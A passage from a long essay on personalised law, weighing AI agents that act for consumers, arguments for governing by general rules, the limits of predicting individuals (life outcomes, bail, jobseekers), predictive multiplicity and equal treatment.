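Inheritance is probably the best candidate for a personalised default, although relatives may still disagree with the result. No other party can write a clause to displace the default, as can happen with standard terms in contracts. Contract defaults are much less promising than their reputation as the mild form of personalised law suggests.

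### Leaving it to the citizen's own agent

In *Transforming Norms*, Toivonen, Ketola and Haapio (2025) would mostly leave the content of the law alone and tailor how the state explains it. They cite an OECD survey in which nearly 20 percent of adults were at the second-lowest level of literacy, able to understand short texts and clearly organised lists but not a typical legal document. An AI system could explain a credit agreement in plain language and apply it to the borrower's finances. It could also get the law wrong, which they recognise as a serious risk. They would also let people adapt rules for themselves, as people already do with wills and contracts, instead of having the state do it.

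Busch, in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026), develops a similar idea for consumer disclosures. The state would require sellers to publish detailed information in a standard format that software can read. Every customer would have access to the same information, and each customer's AI agent would pick out the parts relevant to that customer. EU law has already moved in this direction. Its digital product passport, which will become compulsory for various products between 2026 and 2030, records details such as a product's materials and how to repair or recycle it. Few shoppers would read all that, but an agent could use it to find a washing machine that is easy to repair.

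This arrangement would avoid several problems with tailoring by the state. More information would not overwhelm an agent as it would a person. Neither the state nor the seller would need to build a profile of the customer, though the company that runs the agent might have one. Busch (2020), in *Algorithmic Regulation and Imperfect Enforcement in the Personalized Economy*, warned that personalised rules might be harder to enforce than uniform ones. A single published record should make enforcement simpler, because an inspector would not have to reconstruct what each customer saw.

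The agent also has a simpler alignment target than a model that sets speed limits, because it only has to serve its user. For the same reason, it can't replace most personal duties. It could choose which facts to show its user and perhaps which defaults to reject, but it should not decide how much care its user owes a cyclist.

In 2002, the organisation that sets standards for the web introduced a similar tool, which let browsers compare a website's privacy policy with the user's preferences. It failed because too few companies took part. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes how businesses have also blocked software that acts for their customers. Twitter ended free access for Block Party, an app that let harassed users block many accounts at once, and the startup did not survive. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a bill in the US Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would require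 covered platforms to let authorised agents use their services on the same terms as the user.

Access would not make the agents equally good. Busch considers letting sellers disclose less to customers who use agents, since an agent can look for information elsewhere, but he prefers to require more. If sellers disclosed less, a customer's protection would depend largely on the quality of their agent, which many people can't judge. Under his preferred approach, every agent would start with the same facts, but a better one would still make better use of them. People without an agent could be worse off than they are now if the machine-readable record replaced the ordinary label.

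Agents will also make mistakes. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), from a European think tank, finds that existing rules give little guidance on whether the customer, the agent's provider or the seller should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. If customers bear the loss, poorer people will suffer most, since they can least afford a wrong purchase and may well have the worst agents.

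## The case for governing by general rules

Endicott and Yeung argue that a state should govern mainly by general rules even if it could predict each person's abilities and preferences well, which they doubt. They reason that people and governments both need to be responsible for what they do, and a prediction is not something anyone has done. They set aside the many objections about what could go wrong with personalised law, such as biased data, loss of privacy or officials who abuse the system.

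### What responsibility requires

Endicott and Yeung start from the claims that a state ought to respect people's responsibility for their own lives and that it ought to govern responsibly. They follow the legal philosopher John Gardner in understanding responsibility as the ability to explain oneself and answer for what one does. Nobody can answer in this way for something they didn't do, so people need legal powers to act for themselves, and the state needs officials and institutions that can act on its behalf.

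From this they derive two principles. Private agency means the state must treat people as able to decide and act for themselves. Public agency means the community must act through officials and institutions that can give reasons. Both apply only "in certain crucial respects", so the principles don't rule out every automated decision.

Endicott and Yeung think unrestrained tailoring breaks both principles. If the state gives legal force to a model's inference about what someone wants, that person has not acted. When a model issues a command, no official has weighed the reasons for it, and the state has only required people to obey whatever the system produces. A state that governed entirely this way would leave citizens with little responsibility for their own affairs, and nobody would be responsible for the content of its commands.

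The principles make quite different demands. People may marry foolishly or leave their money to someone undeserving, and it would be a serious injustice for the state to check whether such choices were reasonable. Officials don't have this freedom, because they hold their powers in order to use them responsibly. Public agency makes responsible government possible but doesn't guarantee it. Endicott and Yeung accept that even a dictator could meet this requirement by making himself the only public agent.

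### Wills, marriages and votes

Endicott and Yeung object to inferring a dead person's wishes from other people's wills, because a will is an act, not evidence of a preference. Someone making a will decides what to do with her property and does it by signing the document. This is why the law has formal requirements for wills, which settle what counts as making one.

If the purpose of inheritance law were to satisfy preferences, an accurate model should replace wills too, since people write them in a hurry and forget to update them. The state could then manage everyone's property during their lifetimes. It might send your uncle a present because the data showed that you were fond of him. He might be glad, but he would have no reason to thank you, because you would have done nothing.

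This is a convincing argument against abolishing wills, but Porat and Strahilevitz would leave people free to write them, and that freedom is what private agency protects. For those who die without a will, Endicott and Yeung argue instead that inheritance law may have aims unrelated to the dead person's wishes, such as providing for children or keeping a family in its home. That is a good reason not to assume that better predictions would make better inheritance law, but it doesn't show that a legislature would wrong anyone by following predicted wishes where there is no will. Endicott and Yeung still treat the proposal as a clear case of illegitimate personalisation, which seems to go further than their principle supports. They don't object to software that drafts a will for someone to sign, change or ignore.

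Their example of marriage is deliberately absurd, and nobody is proposing it. Suppose a model could predict which couples would be happy more reliably than the couples themselves, and the state used it to register two people as married and notify them by phone. Even if the prediction were right, the marriage would signify nothing. When two people marry, they tell each other and their community something by doing it, and they take responsibility for making the marriage last. A dating site that suggests partners still leaves the couple to do these things themselves. The example shows that satisfying preferences can't be the whole purpose of the law.

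A state could use prediction either to replace elections or to decide who may vote. If it replaced votes with an analysis of what voters prefer, citizens would lose the one act through which they share in political power, and this would breach both principles. If it kept elections but let a model judge who was mature enough to vote, it could avoid the crudeness of a voting age. But a single voting age also shows that the community refuses to rank its members' judgement when it allocates political power. Endicott and Yeung think the right to vote should come with membership of the community. A citizen whom the model rejected would lose the vote on grounds that the state should not consider, even if the assessment was accurate.

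Ben-Shahar and Porat also stop short of personalising voting rights. Endicott thinks this concession supports a "conclusive refutation" of radical personalisation as a general strategy. The concession does refute the idea that personal rules always serve a law's goal better. But someone can accept that voting is an exception and still want personal rules for driving or shopping, where equal participation matters much less.

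### Driving tests and alcohol limits

Endicott and Yeung would let a machine assess learner drivers by comparing their driving data with everyone else's. The state should let every adult vote or marry if they decide to, but it need not let every adult drive. An applicant loses no agency when a better test replaces a fallible human examiner.

They accept personal alcohol limits for similar reasons. They credit the philosopher Joseph Raz with the point that tailoring can even make people freer, because it can exempt those who pose no danger.

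Smart traffic lights are an easier case. According to Endicott and Yeung, the community doesn't need an official to answer for which lane has a green light at a given moment, because no question of justice depends on it. This is true of most junctions most of the time, but if a system kept one neighbourhood waiting every morning to speed commuters through it, residents could fairly ask who decided that and why.

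With the driving test and the alcohol limit, lawmakers have already chosen dangerous driving as the criterion, and the machine measures it. A personal speed limit is harder to classify. It also depends on measuring danger, but someone has to decide how much safety to give up for other people's time. Endicott and Yeung say they can't give a complete account of which matters are "crucial", so they rely on clear examples. Their principles settle the extreme cases but are less useful for the ones lawmakers are more likely to face.

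### Generality as a condition of law

In the 1960s the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended general rules on grounds unrelated to prediction. He argued that a system of rules has to meet certain conditions to be law at all. *Fuller and the Folk* (Donelson and Hannikainen, 2020) lists eight. Laws must be general, public, intelligible, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They must apply only to what people do after the law is announced, and officials must enforce them as published. A legal system that meets these conditions may still be unjust, but it gives people fair notice of what will get them into trouble.

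In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that general rules protect freedom because, when they are fixed in advance, people can foresee how the state will use its power and plan their own lives. He also thought that a government cannot be impartial if it knows how its decisions will affect particular people. Munaretto's *Das Recht der Singularitäten* (2023) similarly associates general laws with stable expectations and protection from arbitrary treatment.

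Under personalised law, Hayek's point about impartiality applies less to legislators than to whoever builds the model. Legislators who fixed the weights for safety and travel time would not need to know which drivers would get a low limit, so they would be in much the same position as legislators who set income tax rates. But whoever builds the model can see which people a change in the data or the formula would help.

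*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) applies Fuller's conditions to rules made by AI agents. These agents might rewrite the law too quickly for people to keep up, reason in ways that humans can't follow, or demand precautions that only another machine could take. Some online communities of AI agents already have rules that adapt in real time. Kolt's strongest claim is that such rules would cease to be law and become an exercise of arbitrary power, because they are neither general nor public.

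This argument is persuasive if no stable rule lies behind the changing commands. But a smart traffic light also adapts in real time, and the duty to stop at a red light is still general and public. The same could be true of a speed limit that changes hourly under a published formula. Fuller's condition, as Donelson and Hannikainen state it, requires a general rule of conduct but doesn't specify how broad the rule must be.

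In *Autonomy by Algorithm*, Auer (2022) considers how algorithms affect the idea of a legal person. An "individual" is literally someone who can't be divided, and modern law deals with each person as a whole. Algorithms now describe people in such detail that it has become possible to deal with their data instead. Auer warns that the person might then become "divisible, calculable, predictable and unfree" (quoted in Karavas and Salihu, 2025, *The Legal Subject in the Society of Singularities*).

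Karavas and Salihu explain the history behind this criticism. In the guild-based societies of the Middle Ages, people had fixed roles and personal obligations. The modern legal person is an empty form by comparison, but critics of personalised law think this emptiness made people free and equal. Holmes's objection to personal standards was about measurement, but the critics think the law should ignore many personal differences even when the state can measure them.

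Modern states have long departed from this ideal by making special rules for certain groups, such as employees and consumers. Karavas and Salihu point out that these rules still rely on standard roles, whereas personalised law is supposed to capture each person's particular character. They doubt that it would. Online advertisers assemble a different profile of the same person for each purpose, and a state that did the same would be fitting its rules to profiles it had put together itself.

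In *The future of the law*, Auer (2024) uses "granular" to describe law tailored to the individual and their situation. Auer asks whether such law can provide legal certainty and equality, and raises fundamental concerns about the rule of law. The worry about dividing people up applies much less to a norm that is granular in a narrower sense, such as a fine set by income band. A driver can recognise their own income as a fact about themselves, and setting the fine doesn't require a profile of the rest of their life.

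### What ordinary people count as law

Endicott thinks law is impersonal by nature. If most people use the word "law" that way, that would be some evidence for his view. Donelson and Hannikainen ran experiments to test whether people accept Fuller's conditions, with 242 American adults who had no legal training and 73 members of bar associations, most of them lawyers.

In the first experiment, participants chose between a statement of each condition and its opposite. One group answered about actual laws, another said whether laws in imaginary "Faraway nations" could be otherwise, and a third did both. Across all three groups, 57 percent of the laypeople's answers favoured generality, short of the two-thirds that the researchers had chosen as their test of wide support. Support was highest for the condition that laws be public (70 percent) and lowest for the condition that they be consistent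 (29 percent).

People's answers also depended heavily on whether the question was abstract or concrete. In another experiment, 104 laypeople considered the conditions both ways. In one concrete case, a state fined anyone who drove faster than 80 kilometres per hour on a highway and also anyone who drove slower than 85. Across all eight conditions, participants sided with Fuller about 67 percent of the time when the questions were abstract, but when they read about particular laws that broke his conditions, they said only 21 percent of the time that these were not truly laws.

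The lawyers were also inconsistent, endorsing on average 67 percent of the conditions for the imaginary nations but 47 percent for actual laws. Their answers did not differ reliably from those of laypeople, although the sample was small.

These results are weak evidence that everyone understands law to be general. They are even weaker evidence on whether a state may tailor its rules, because no participant judged a personal speed limit or said whether they would accept one. A person might call such a limit a law and still think the state had no right to impose it. The agency argument also doesn't depend on whether people call the limit a law.

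### Why law is not like medicine

Supporters of personalised law often compare it with medicine. Doctors get better results when they fit treatment to the patient, and Ben-Shahar asks why law should be any different. Endicott replies that law does not treat, teach or nurture. A doctor wants to make one patient well, and that patient doesn't benefit from someone else getting the same dose. Hospitals use standard doses because they are cheaper or because staff don't have time to work out something better. A law is supposed to order a community, which often requires people to follow the same rule. It would be disastrous, for example, to let a model decide which side of the road each person drives on.

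Ben-Shahar and Porat agree that everyone should drive on the same side of the road, so the example doesn't settle much. But Endicott is right that comparing personal rules to personal medicine hides a difference in what needs justifying. If a personal treatment works better and the hospital can afford it, it usually needs little further justification. A personal legal rule may work better for its recipient and still be worse for everyone else. Endicott and Yeung add that uniformity can have social value in medicine too, since it can express solidarity and protect patients who would be expensive to treat.

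Levy adds that personalised medicine developed among professionals who have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first, work under professional regulation and rely on tested evidence. Patients therefore have some reason to trust a doctor who treats them differently from other patients. Legal systems lack this framework, and in Levy's view efficiency can't make up for its absence.

The objection is strongest for duties. A road authority that lowers someone's speed limit acts mainly for other people, so it couldn't promise to put that driver first. The objection is weaker for benefits such as a tailored warning, where lawmakers could require whoever chooses the warning to act in the recipient's interests. A longer right to cancel a purchase falls in between, because it helps the buyer at the seller's expense.

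Levy also suggests that automation may erode the differences in behaviour that personalised law relies on. If cars drove themselves, for instance, separating careful drivers from reckless ones would serve little purpose. Levy would confine personalised law to narrow areas with strict safeguards.

### Reasons from a public objective

A supporter of personalised law could answer Endicott and Yeung by pointing to the objective. No official may have thought about the command that a particular driver receives, but the legislature could have debated and enacted the goal behind it. Take the earlier objective for a speed limit, which weighs crash harm against travel time, and give each part a simple form:

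*a* × *rv*² + *b* × (1/*v*)

Here *v* is the speed and *r* is the driver's riskiness. With the same weights for everyone, the sum is smallest when *v*³ = *b*/(2*ar*), so a driver eight times as risky as another gets half the speed limit, perhaps 30 instead of 60.

Ministers could defend this formula in public, and an official could show the driver how a limit of 30 follows from it. Endicott and Yeung argue that an account of how a system reached its output is not a reason for the output. That is true of a technical description of a model's inner workings, but here the reason comes from the objective, and the model only estimates *r*, much as a breathalyser gives a reading. Since Endicott and Yeung accept personal alcohol limits, they should probably accept that a public objective can provide reasons for some other personal duties.

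The legislature's instructions won't always be enough to explain a driver's limit. If it had told the system only to "maximise public welfare", the people who built the system would have had to choose *a* and *b* themselves, and ministers could not have explained why the limit was 30 and not 40. The state must also be able to defend its use of the facts behind the estimate of *r*. A history of crashes would be a good reason to lower someone's limit. If the estimate rested only on the fact that people with similar shopping habits crash more often, the state would have evidence of risk but would struggle to explain to the driver why their shopping should affect how fast they may drive.

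The affordability tax that Endicott rejects is harder to defend in this way. A legislature could enact the goal that people pay what they can afford, but much disagreement about tax is over what that means. Someone has to decide whether a family that spends heavily on caring for a relative can afford less than one that spends the same amount on holidays. If a model decides such questions from spending patterns, a public objective leaves out the part of the reasoning that taxpayers most need to hear.

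### Human officials and machine tribunals

The argument also counts against some decisions that officials make about particular people without following a precise rule. Endicott says it would be disastrous to let even honest tax collectors charge each person whatever they thought that person could afford. But Endicott and Yeung accept that every legal system needs some discretion, and they see nothing wrong with a police officer directing traffic. Where more is at stake, they expect safeguards such as hearings, reasons and appeals, though they admit that these only reduce arbitrary decisions and don't eliminate them.

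Endicott and Yeung's hardest case is an overworked tribunal that wants to pass on its simpler disputes, either to newly qualified solicitors or to a model trained on its past decisions. They would choose the solicitors, even if the model predicted the tribunal's decisions perfectly and the solicitors sometimes made mistakes. The solicitors would listen to each side's arguments and assess them under the law, while the model would only match the case to a pattern.

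This preference could lead to more wrong decisions. If the solicitors agreed with the senior tribunal in 90 percent of cases and the model in 98 percent, choosing the solicitors would give eight more people in every hundred a result the senior tribunal would have rejected. Endicott and Yeung think the arbitrariness that remains under the rule of law is worth accepting, but some of those eight people might reasonably prefer the right result to a hearing.

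AI has also changed since they wrote in 2021. Their machine tribunal couldn't consider an argument, but Kolt describes AI agents that can interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. A system that reads both sides' arguments and answers them provides much of what they found missing. Better technology doesn't weaken their objection that no one would be responsible for a machine's decisions. They foresaw machines whose decisions nobody could tell apart from a court's, and thought that, for this reason, even these would only simulate judgment.

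People can, however, take responsibility for what a machine has written. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law that ChatGPT had drafted, and the politicians who voted for it were as accountable for it as for any other law. Endicott and Yeung accept that even a machine tribunal might be compatible with the rule of law if people could appeal its decisions.

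## How well a model can predict one person

Endicott and Yeung's objection would stand even if a model could predict people almost perfectly. The case for personalised law depends more on accurate prediction, because its benefits come from knowing how people differ. In the example with two drivers, whose riskiness was 2 and 6, the precision benefit was 4, but a real state would have to estimate each driver's riskiness.

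### What errors do to the gain

A common measure of a model's accuracy is R², the share of the variation between people that the model explains. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing the average for everyone. In the driver example, the loss from a wrong standard grows with the square of the error, and R² is also a measure of squared errors. If lawmakers set each driver's standard at the best available prediction of their riskiness, then

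gain = R² × full precision benefit

At an R² of 0.2 the gain falls from 4 to 0.8, and the state still has to pay for the data and administration.

The formula assumes that predictions stay close to the average when the evidence about someone is weak, but raw estimates may not. Suppose the state uses raw estimates that are off by 2 for each driver. The loss is then 2 per driver, the same as under the uniform standard, so the gain is zero. If the estimates are off by 3, the two drivers' combined loss is 5 more than under the uniform standard.

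Lawmakers can recover some of the gain by giving the estimates less weight. If the estimates are off by 2, too high as often as too low, setting each standard halfway between the estimate and the average gives a gain of 2. When the evidence is weak, a sensible personalised law would therefore be much closer to a uniform one than the model's raw scores suggest.

### Predicting how lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers scored the entries on outcomes they had withheld from the teams. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables, but according to *Large language models predict cognition and education…* (Wolfram, 2025), the best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation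 in grades and hardship, and about 5 percent for traits such as "grit".

Predictions were also weak for most of a much larger set of outcomes than those six. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset…*, used the same study of families to predict 484 outcomes, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, which in the driver example would leave a gain of 0.12. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few were much more predictable, such as household income (R² of 0.53) and whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent (0.63).

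The complicated models also added very little. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression that used a single variable, and the median improvement in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was only 0.06. If one recorded fact predicts nearly as well as thousands, a granular norm based on that fact can capture most of the gain, and people can check it themselves.

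These forecasts looked six years ahead, while public agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to learn why such predictions go wrong. One reason is that important events happen after the data collection ends, and a longer forecast leaves more time for them.

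Cantrell and colleagues worked with a sample of 2,121 families, so more data might improve predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams had government records on all of the nearly six million residents in that age group. The best model from these teams identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but 45 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did not. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people did little to improve the predictions.

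Other teams used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. Their best model identified 66 percent of the new parents, and 91 percent of the people it picked out had a child. The survey's advantage over the records shrank once Sivak and colleagues adjusted for its higher share of parents, but models built on the records never did better. The survey asked people whether they planned to have children, and a model that used only those answers did better than most of the models the teams submitted. A state that wants to know what people intend may learn more by asking them than by analysing their records.

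Chance also limits these predictions. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conceiving and carrying a pregnancy, and found that it would prevent perfect prediction even for someone who knew every couple's plans. Chance accounted for only part of the errors, so better data or methods could still reduce them.

Language models have had mixed results. One trained on the Dutch records did slightly worse than a standard method in the 2024 competition, though newer models may do better. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 65,000 German life histories written as text. It predicted the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage or a change of job, correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best conventional model. Its lead was much larger when it also had to predict the person's age at the event, with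 both correct in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent.

Wolfram got far better results from a different kind of data. At age eleven, British children born in 1958 wrote an essay of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn the essays into numbers and combined these with genetic data and teachers' ratings. Together, they predicted cognitive ability with an R² of 0.7 and how far the children went in education with an R² of 0.38. The low figures in other studies are therefore partly a result of the data they used. However, the children took some of the ability tests at the same age as they wrote the essay, so predicting those scores is closer to measuring ability than to forecasting it. A state using this method would have to keep children's schoolwork, genetic data and teachers' ratings for decades.

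### Bail and help for the unemployed

Even a poor prediction can be better than what it replaces. Casey and Niblett rely on a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. An American judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial must weigh the risk that the person will flee or commit a crime against the burden of detention. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases and found that its risk estimates could allow courts to both detain fewer people and reduce crime. They found similar results in national data. The judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative.

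The comparison is difficult because Kleinberg and colleagues could observe new crimes only by defendants whom judges had released, so they had to estimate what the others would have done. Judges may also have had aims besides preventing crime and flight. But later research is consistent with their findings. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct before trial.

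This is good evidence for giving judges a model's estimate. It is much weaker evidence for personalised law in general, because bail judges already decide case by case, whereas a personal speed limit would replace a general rule. Matching human accuracy is also no great achievement in this field. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid, who asked 400 people online to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, and a risk tool that many American courts use was right 65 percent.

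Suppose a model sorted drivers into the two types in the earlier example and was right 65 percent of the time. Giving each driver the standard for their predicted type would be 1.6 worse than the uniform standard. If the state instead moved each standard towards the average as far as the model's error rate justified, the result would be 0.36 better than the uniform standard.

Weak predictions can be more useful for targeting public help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used German records on 274,515 jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. The model's R² was only 0.15. But if an employment office had contacted the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, it would have reached 56 percent of those who were then unemployed for more than a year, compared with 25 percent if it had contacted a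 quarter at random.

To reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would have to contact about 40 percent of all jobseekers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared two ways of reaching more people: improving the model, and contacting more jobseekers with the same model. Over a wide range, contacting another 10 percent of jobseekers helped more than raising R² by 0.1. Better prediction helped most when the office had no useful model to start with or when its model was already nearly perfect. The office would also have to compare costs, since extra caseworkers may be more expensive than extra data.

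They also tried a decision tree simple enough to fit on one page. It did only slightly worse than the full model, and a caseworker could explain it to a jobseeker. As with Cantrell and colleagues' one-variable regressions, a finer general rule seems to achieve most of what a complex model can.

The analysis assumes that contacting someone who would soon have found work anyway does no harm. That is reasonable when a wrong prediction leads to an offer of advice, but not when it leads to a lower speed limit or a night in jail.

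### When accurate models disagree

A supporter of personal speed limits could say that most of these studies use the wrong test. If half of drivers had a 5 percent chance of an accident and half had a 15 percent chance, a model that estimated each driver's risk exactly would have an R² of only about 0.03 for predicting who crashed, because crashes would depend mostly on luck. Its estimates would still give lawmakers everything they needed to set each driver's standard. The formula for the gain uses the R² for predicting risk, but researchers can usually measure only the R² for predicting outcomes.

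*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* warns that R² is hard to compare across the Fragile Families results because the events being predicted differ so much in frequency. Only 6 percent of the families in the training data had been evicted, while 23 percent had taken part in job training.

This is a good answer for laws that depend on risk, but it doesn't help with a default rule for inheritance, which has to match one person's actual wishes. It also creates a problem, because nobody can observe a driver's true risk. The state can check whether about 150 of every 1,000 drivers with a predicted risk of 15 percent have an accident, but not whether 15 percent was the right figure for any one of them.

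Two models can pass that kind of check and still give different answers about the same driver, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If each model is right about 80 people in the same group of 100, and the two are never wrong about the same person, they will give opposite answers about 40 of the 100. Small choices by the developer, such as which sample of past cases to use and which settings to try, can produce such differences.

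*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find people about whom similarly accurate models disagree. A developer trains many such models and calculates, for each person, the share that disagree with the majority. If 120 of 200 models classify a driver as dangerous and 80 classify the same driver as safe, this "conflict ratio" is 0.4. The highest possible value is 0.5.

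The method was tested on invented data in which the outcomes of half the cases were effectively random. Models trained on the same sample mostly agreed even about these cases, which hid the problem. The disagreement appeared when each model was trained on a different random selection of the data. Some of the measured conflict comes from worse models, because the generous definition of similar accuracy includes models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one.

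*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance also gave different predictions for the same patient. More powerful models disagreed less because they were more accurate.

When equally accurate models disagree about a person, accuracy can't explain the decision that person receives. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses Black, Raghavan and Solon's phrase for this problem, a "crisis of justifiability". A rejected loan applicant can reasonably ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. A driver given a low personalized speed limit could ask the state the same question.

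*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a method by Roth and Tolbert that partly remedies this by bringing two models' predictions closer together. Suppose one model predicts an average risk of 15 percent for a group of drivers and the other predicts 5 percent. Accident records for that group can't match both, so the developer can correct at least one model and then look for the next disagreement. The corrections can only improve accuracy, and the two models end up giving nearly the same probabilities for almost everyone.

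Models can agree on a prediction about a person and all be wrong. In the Dutch competition, the five best models built on government records all missed the same 21 percent of new parents. A low conflict ratio can mean that every model lacks the same information.

### A right to be an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a model's good average accuracy doesn't entitle a decision-maker to assume that it suits the person in front of them. Before using the model for a decision that would harm someone, the decision-maker should take care to rule out that this person is an exception. The greater the harm, the more certain they should be. American law contains a similar idea. In 1976, the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

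Personalised law takes close account of the individual, which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation. They think this is only part of what this right requires, and that the decision-maker must also consider how uncertain the prediction is and how much harm the decision could do.

More detail about a person leaves fewer people to compare them with. Ten yes-or-no facts would divide 100,000 past drivers into 1,024 groups averaging about 98 people each. Twenty facts would allow more than a million groups, most of them empty. A model can fill the gaps using data from similar groups, but then its prediction for a driver is again based on people who differ from that driver.

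Another reason is that some of what will happen is not yet in anyone's data. A college can't know which friends an applicant will make or whether they will take a job during term. It also never sees how the applicants it turned down would have done, just as a court never sees what detained defendants would have done on release. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme case of a state deciding whether to lock up a newborn who is predicted to commit murder one day. Even with every fact available at birth, the prediction would be far too uncertain to justify the harm.

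The right doesn't let people escape a decision just because they dislike it. A decision can respect the right even when the prediction is wrong, and can violate it even when the prediction is correct. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes reach the correct result, but without considering whether the method suited the defendant.

Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination cases. The person affected by a decision would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would take excessive resources or seriously harm others. The person could then propose an alternative that avoids both problems.

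General rules have exceptions too, yet the state can fine a driver for breaking a uniform alcohol limit without first showing that the driver isn't an exception. Cen and Raghavan answer that errors in data-driven rules are harder to foresee and can affect the same person repeatedly. One employer may overlook a good applicant whom another would hire, but if every employer uses the same algorithm, the applicant may never get an interview. This answer works better for private decisions than for a national speed limit, which also applies everywhere.

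The right is strongest where a model would leave someone worse off than the general rule would. A state could respect it by setting personal limits only for drivers with a long and consistent record, and applying the general rule to anyone whose conflict ratio was high or whose data were thin. Fewer people would benefit, but the formula for the gain suggests that the loss would be small, since weak evidence justifies little tailoring.

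### Where the predictions are good enough

The case for tailoring is most convincing when the state can measure the relevant fact shortly before the rule applies. A personal alcohol limit based on how someone is driving tonight needs hardly any forecasting. A personal speed limit needs more, although insurers' tracking records at least describe the behaviour the limit is meant to control. None of these studies tested such records, so a state would have to show how well the records predict accidents before relying on them.

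Help for jobseekers also passes, even with an R² of 0.15, because the office can make up for errors by contacting more people. Bail passes in a narrower sense. Someone has to predict what the defendant will do, and a model can improve that prediction, but the harm of detention is a strong reason to let a judge hear why this defendant may be different. Income is among the more predictable outcomes, but a state that sets fines by income can usually look it up.

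Inheritance is a less certain candidate for personalised rules than its reputation suggests. In the earlier example, a model had to divide more than 70 percent of estates correctly to do better than making everyone write a will, and these studies give no reason to assume it would. The Dutch results do support Porat and Strahilevitz's plan to collect considered choices instead of guessing from behaviour, as well as the simpler policy of asking people what they want while they are alive.

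Long-range forecasts about young people are the weakest basis for tailoring rules. Ben-Shahar's "statutory safety score" could reasonably use a learner's recent driving to decide whether they are ready for a licence, but it would be much harder to defend if it relied on their childhood. In Cantrell and colleagues' study, the median R² was 0.11 for outcomes concerning only a parent and 0.02 for those concerning only the teenager.

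## Whether different rules can treat people as equals

A state that predicted people accurately might still treat them unfairly. Statues of Justitia, the Roman goddess of justice, often wear a blindfold to show that a judge should ignore who the parties are. Ben-Shahar would take the blindfold off and let the law take into account everything relevant about a person. He and Porat think this could make people more equal.

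### Equal treatment of unequal people

Ben-Shahar and Porat start their defence from a remark by Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice, that "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals". On this view, if two people differ in a way that matters, a rule that ignores the difference is unjust to at least one of them. In his interview with the University of Chicago Law School, Ben-Shahar recalled how the writer Anatole France mocked equal laws for forbidding rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, beg and steal bread. *Personalization and Distributive Justice*, a chapter of Ben-Shahar and Porat's book, argues that a just system should treat people differently if they deserve or need different things.

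Critics partly accept the case for different rules, and the disagreement is mostly about which differences should count. Busch and Hellgardt agree in *The Law between Singularity and Equality* that the law must treat unequal cases unequally. *Equal Law in an Unequal World* (2014) calls general law a fundamental demand of legal morality, but discusses the worry that it helps sustain inequality between people with different abilities and resources.

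American constitutional law tightly restricts sorting people by race or sex. *Personalized Law and Equal Protection*, another chapter of the book, responds to the fear that tailoring would do this by arguing that a model which weighs many attributes doesn't single out a class for uniform treatment. If an inheritance default depended only on sex, every married woman would get the same one, but two women could get quite different defaults if sex were one of fifty facts. Ben-Shahar describes each person as "a pool of one", and expects each factor to have only a marginal weight and most to be less sensitive ones such as income, employment and past behaviour.

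### A tax on height

If rules should depend on relevant differences, lawmakers need to know what counts as relevant. One possible answer is that a trait is relevant if it helps predict something that matters for the law's purpose.

*The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2009) shows where this answer can lead. It uses a standard theory of taxation in which the government tries to maximize total well-being. Such a government would like to tax people's ability to earn, but it can't observe ability, so it taxes income, which discourages work. If it also taxes a trait that goes with higher wages and that people can't change, such as height, it can raise money without discouraging work.

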